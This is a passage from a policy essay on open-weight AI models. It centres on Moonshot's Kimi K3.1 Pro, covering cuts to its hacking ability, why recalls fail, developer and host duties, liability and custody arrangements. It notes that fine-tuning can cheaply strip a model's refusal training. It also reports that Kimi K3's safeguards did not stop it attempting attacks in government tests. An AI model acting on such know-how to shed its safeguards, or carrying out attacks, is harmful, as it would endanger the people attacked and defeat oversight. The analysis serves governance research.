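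Moonshot found that the model became better at hacking as its training progressed. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

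A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the version Moonshot published solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but the published version still solved about nine-tenths as many tasks as the uncut one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

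Moonshot had to do this before publication because anyone who has the weights can remove or avoid most other safeguards. A hosted model's filters are separate programs on the provider's servers, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to run them. Training a model to refuse changes the weights, but more training can undo it. According to a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), stripping the safeguards from a recent model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

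Missing knowledge is harder to restore, because someone has to find suitable material and train the model on it. But removing knowledge affects every user. A host could give its full model to trusted security teams and a restricted one to the public, while Moonshot had to choose one level of hacking skill for both a hospital's defenders and the criminals attacking it.

Moonshot defends the level it chose by comparing it with other models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight model scored 85.7% on the same test, so Moonshot wasn't giving hackers something much better than they already had. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting organizations check software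 that nobody has examined for years.

Both points are reasonable, but the comparison with hosted models is less reassuring than it looks. Moonshot notes that K3.1 Pro is less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. A hacker who uses one of those closed models has to get past its filters and may lose the account. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in government tests, the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

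The standard also automatically permits more dangerous open models as closed models improve. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends judging Chinese models by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. That seems the better test for open models, because nobody can reverse their release.

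### Why a recall fails

If Moonshot discovered a serious fault in K3.1 Pro, it could take the weights off Hugging Face, publish a corrected version and ask everyone to switch, but nobody would have to. Moonshot would have no list of the people running copies, and those who had downloaded the model to commit crimes would be the least likely to cooperate. O'Brien and colleagues left downloadable models out of their guide to correcting AI after release for roughly this reason.

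Many people also run modified copies. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Developers retrain an open model, rename it and build it into products, and other people then modify those versions. A business that buys one of these products may never learn which model it contains, so it wouldn't know that a recall notice applied to it.

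The two House committees saw this problem when they investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which had adopted Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes their warning that removing such models from American companies would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees base this on the case of Huawei and ZTE. American phone networks kept buying the two companies' equipment after an official warning in 2012, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

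The committees give a less dramatic estimate for AI, saying that replacing the modified copies "can take months of work", though finding them is far harder than finding a radio on a tower. They worry more about dependence on China than about criminals, but a company that had to replace a model for safety reasons would face the same work.

One of their recommendations, an AI "bill of materials", would help with either problem. If companies had to list the models inside their products, a warning could at least reach honest users. It wouldn't stop attackers. According to the committees, one breached several South Korean financial institutions this autumn using a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If that attacker was running a downloaded copy, DeepSeek couldn't have cut off access by closing an account.

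### Giving up custody to escape duties

Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One hosts its model and pays for classifiers, investigators and staff who can talk to the police at any hour, while the other publishes its weights and does nothing more. If duties simply follow custody, the second company has no duties when a criminal uses its model, even though nobody can stop him because the company released the weights.

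This probably isn't why companies publish weights today. Lawfare quotes Zixuan Li of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) as saying that companies do it to contribute to research and win acceptance overseas. Hosting also makes money, and Moonshot still hosts K3.1 Pro for its own customers. But each new duty on hosts makes publishing a little more attractive, especially to a company that earns little from hosting.

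A developer doesn't end its responsibility for a model by giving up control of it, because it has complete control when it makes that decision. Similarly, the keeper of a tiger can't end his responsibility by opening the cage, though he might by handing the tiger to a competent zoo. Posting weights on the internet is more like opening the cage, since the developer doesn't choose who receives them.

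Developers who release a model's weights may have a heavier duty before release than those who host it. In an invented example, a fault causes the same amount of harm every month. A host finds and fixes it after two months, but people go on using a published model for two years, so the published model does 12 times as much harm. To keep the expected harm equal, its developer would have to make the fault 12 times less likely before release. The ratio would be lower if many users installed a corrected version, and higher if people used the faulty one for longer.

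Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test what the model can do after retraining, because attackers will retrain it. The developer should also host the model for a while and look for misuse. Moonshot allowed less than two weeks between its announcement and its deadline for publishing the weights, which is hardly enough time to notice misuse by a patient criminal. Waiting a few months would lose it some goodwill among developers but could reveal problems that no one had thought to test for.

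Governments could require such checks. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging Chinese policy that would let developers release basic models freely, require a security review for the most advanced and keep the most sensitive in China. AsiaOne reports that China has also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Reviewers would still have to forecast misuse, which OpenAI did badly with the far weaker GPT-3. A government that reviews models for safety may also block them for political reasons.

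**Duties on whoever runs the copy.** Publishing a model's weights passes custody of the copies from the developer to other people. A cloud company that offers K3.1 Pro can monitor requests and cut off users much as Moonshot can on its own servers. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the NTIA, a US government agency, favours assigning responsibility according to role and control, and treats a company that retrains a model as a developer in its own right. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to set good practice in security testing for cloud companies that run models from developers they have no reason to trust.

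Requiring hosts to monitor use works better for very large models. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 2.8 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a good laptop, so most people will use it through a company that has the hardware. A smaller model can run on a home computer, where the user would be the only person with a duty to monitor. Criminal organizations and intelligence services can afford their own servers even for a large model, so duties on hosts would reach most of its users but probably not the most dangerous ones.

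In deciding whether a developer is liable for publishing a model's weights, a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have published them knowing that it could never take them back. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that nobody currently bears responsibility for harm from published weights. It calls on Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of models and to settle how developers and platforms such as Hugging Face should divide that liability.

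Liability spares legislators from having to predict every danger. But it would still be hard to prove which model a criminal used, and an American judgment may be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. A university laboratory that gave a useful model away might also face the same claim as a company worth billions. Courts should therefore require proof of carelessness and compare the harm with what a hosted version would have allowed. A developer that published a model after serious testing, when similar ones were already available, would usually have a good defence.

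The duty to test a model before release has to be the main safeguard, because it applies while somebody can still prevent the harm. Hosts with duties of their own can then catch some of the problems the tests missed, and the threat of liability gives developers a reason to test carefully.

### The case for open weights

A rule that made every release difficult would also do harm, partly because open models can protect privacy. Lawyers and psychiatric clinics can run them on their own computers, so the conversations never reach a provider's servers, where a contractor, hacker or government could read them. People who have stopped confiding in a hosted chatbot for fear that a stranger might be reading might trust only an open model.

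Releasing a model's weights also benefits researchers. EleutherAI, a group that set out to build an open model like GPT-3, argues in *Why release a large language model* that releasing one allows more safety research. Shevlane replies that a host can let outsiders study a model without giving them the weights, for example by running their analysis on its own servers and sending back the results. That would satisfy many researchers, but the host decides who gets access, and it has little reason to grant it to someone who wants to show that its product is dangerous.

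Open models also give customers a way to leave a provider. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes a letter in which even the chairmen investigating DoorDash acknowledged that such models can be capable, cheaper and easier to customize. A company with its own copy doesn't have to accept a price rise or a sudden withdrawal. Similarly, a novelist with GPT-4o's weights on her own machine could have kept using the model after it was withdrawn.

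The broadest argument is that no single company should decide what everyone may do with AI. Shevlane answers that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how other people's uses affect them. He would have governments or independent bodies set the rules that hosts apply. He also doubts that wide access helps the weak most. He notes that when handcuffs became widely available, the police gained more than the public did, because the police had the authority to arrest people.

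Shevlane is right about power over others but undervalues the freedom to refuse a provider's power over oneself. A dissident with an open model no longer depends on a company that her government can pressure, even though she gains no vote on AI policy. Shevlane's independent rules would help her only if her government allowed them.

These benefits are large, and the added danger small, for a model that summarizes documents or helps with homework. The case for keeping custody is strong only when a model could help someone cause grave harm that its developer could stop if it kept custody. A sensible law would leave most models alone and apply the heavy duty before release only to the few that reach that level.

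### Partial custody

Between a company's own chatbot and a downloaded file are many arrangements in which several parties each have some custody. What each of them can see and stop depends on the contract as well as the technology, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Arrangement | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer |
| Another company's app, using the developer's API | Developer sees requests; app company also knows the users | App company can remove a user; developer can block requests or the whole app |
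| Developer's model sold through a cloud company | Cloud company and its customer; developer may see little | Cloud company and its customer; developer if its contract allows |
| Hosted model with zero data retention | Provider's software, briefly; customer, if it keeps records | Provider and customer |
| Version retrained on the provider's servers | Provider and customer | Provider and customer |
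| Downloaded weights on rented computers | Whoever runs the model; computer's owner usually can't read the requests | Whoever runs the model; computer's owner can end the rental |
| Downloaded weights on one's own computers | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

When a company builds an app on another company's API, one of them may hold the evidence and the other the user's name. The Center for American Progress's *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) gives the example of My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Users who reported a bad reply in the app reached only Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require its customers to pass such reports on. OpenAI might therefore never learn of a fault that only it could fix.

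OpenAI's software might flag a message from an unnamed user who is planning a murder, while Snapchat knows whose account it is but hasn't read the message. Neither company can give the police a useful warning alone. Their contract should require each to alert the other quickly and specify which one investigates. Otherwise each may assume the other is investigating.

Zero data retention creates a different gap in monitoring, because the provider deletes each request and reply as soon as it has answered. A hospital or a bank may have excellent reasons to want this. The provider can still run a classifier on each incoming request and refuse to answer, but it has no history to help it recognize an attack spread over several weeks. It also can't check past requests when somebody sends it a warning.

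The customer can do both if it keeps its own records. A provider should therefore offer zero retention only to customers that it has vetted and that agree to investigate when it alerts them. Microsoft did part of this in 2024. The Center for American Progress found that, of six large developers, only Microsoft reviewed and approved customers who wanted reduced abuse monitoring. Microsoft asked about their organization and industry, and allowed the change for seven narrow uses. A criminal could lie on the form, but a small company with no history would at least look odd if it asked for zero retention.

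Retraining does little to divide custody. If a customer retrains a model on the provider's servers, the provider still holds the new weights and can test or delete them. It should test them, because retraining can weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm. If the customer has instead downloaded an open model and retrained it, the original developer can do nothing about the result. A company that removes the refusals from K3.1 Pro and sells access to the new version is both the developer and the host of that version, and should have the same duties to the public that Moonshot would have if it had done this itself.
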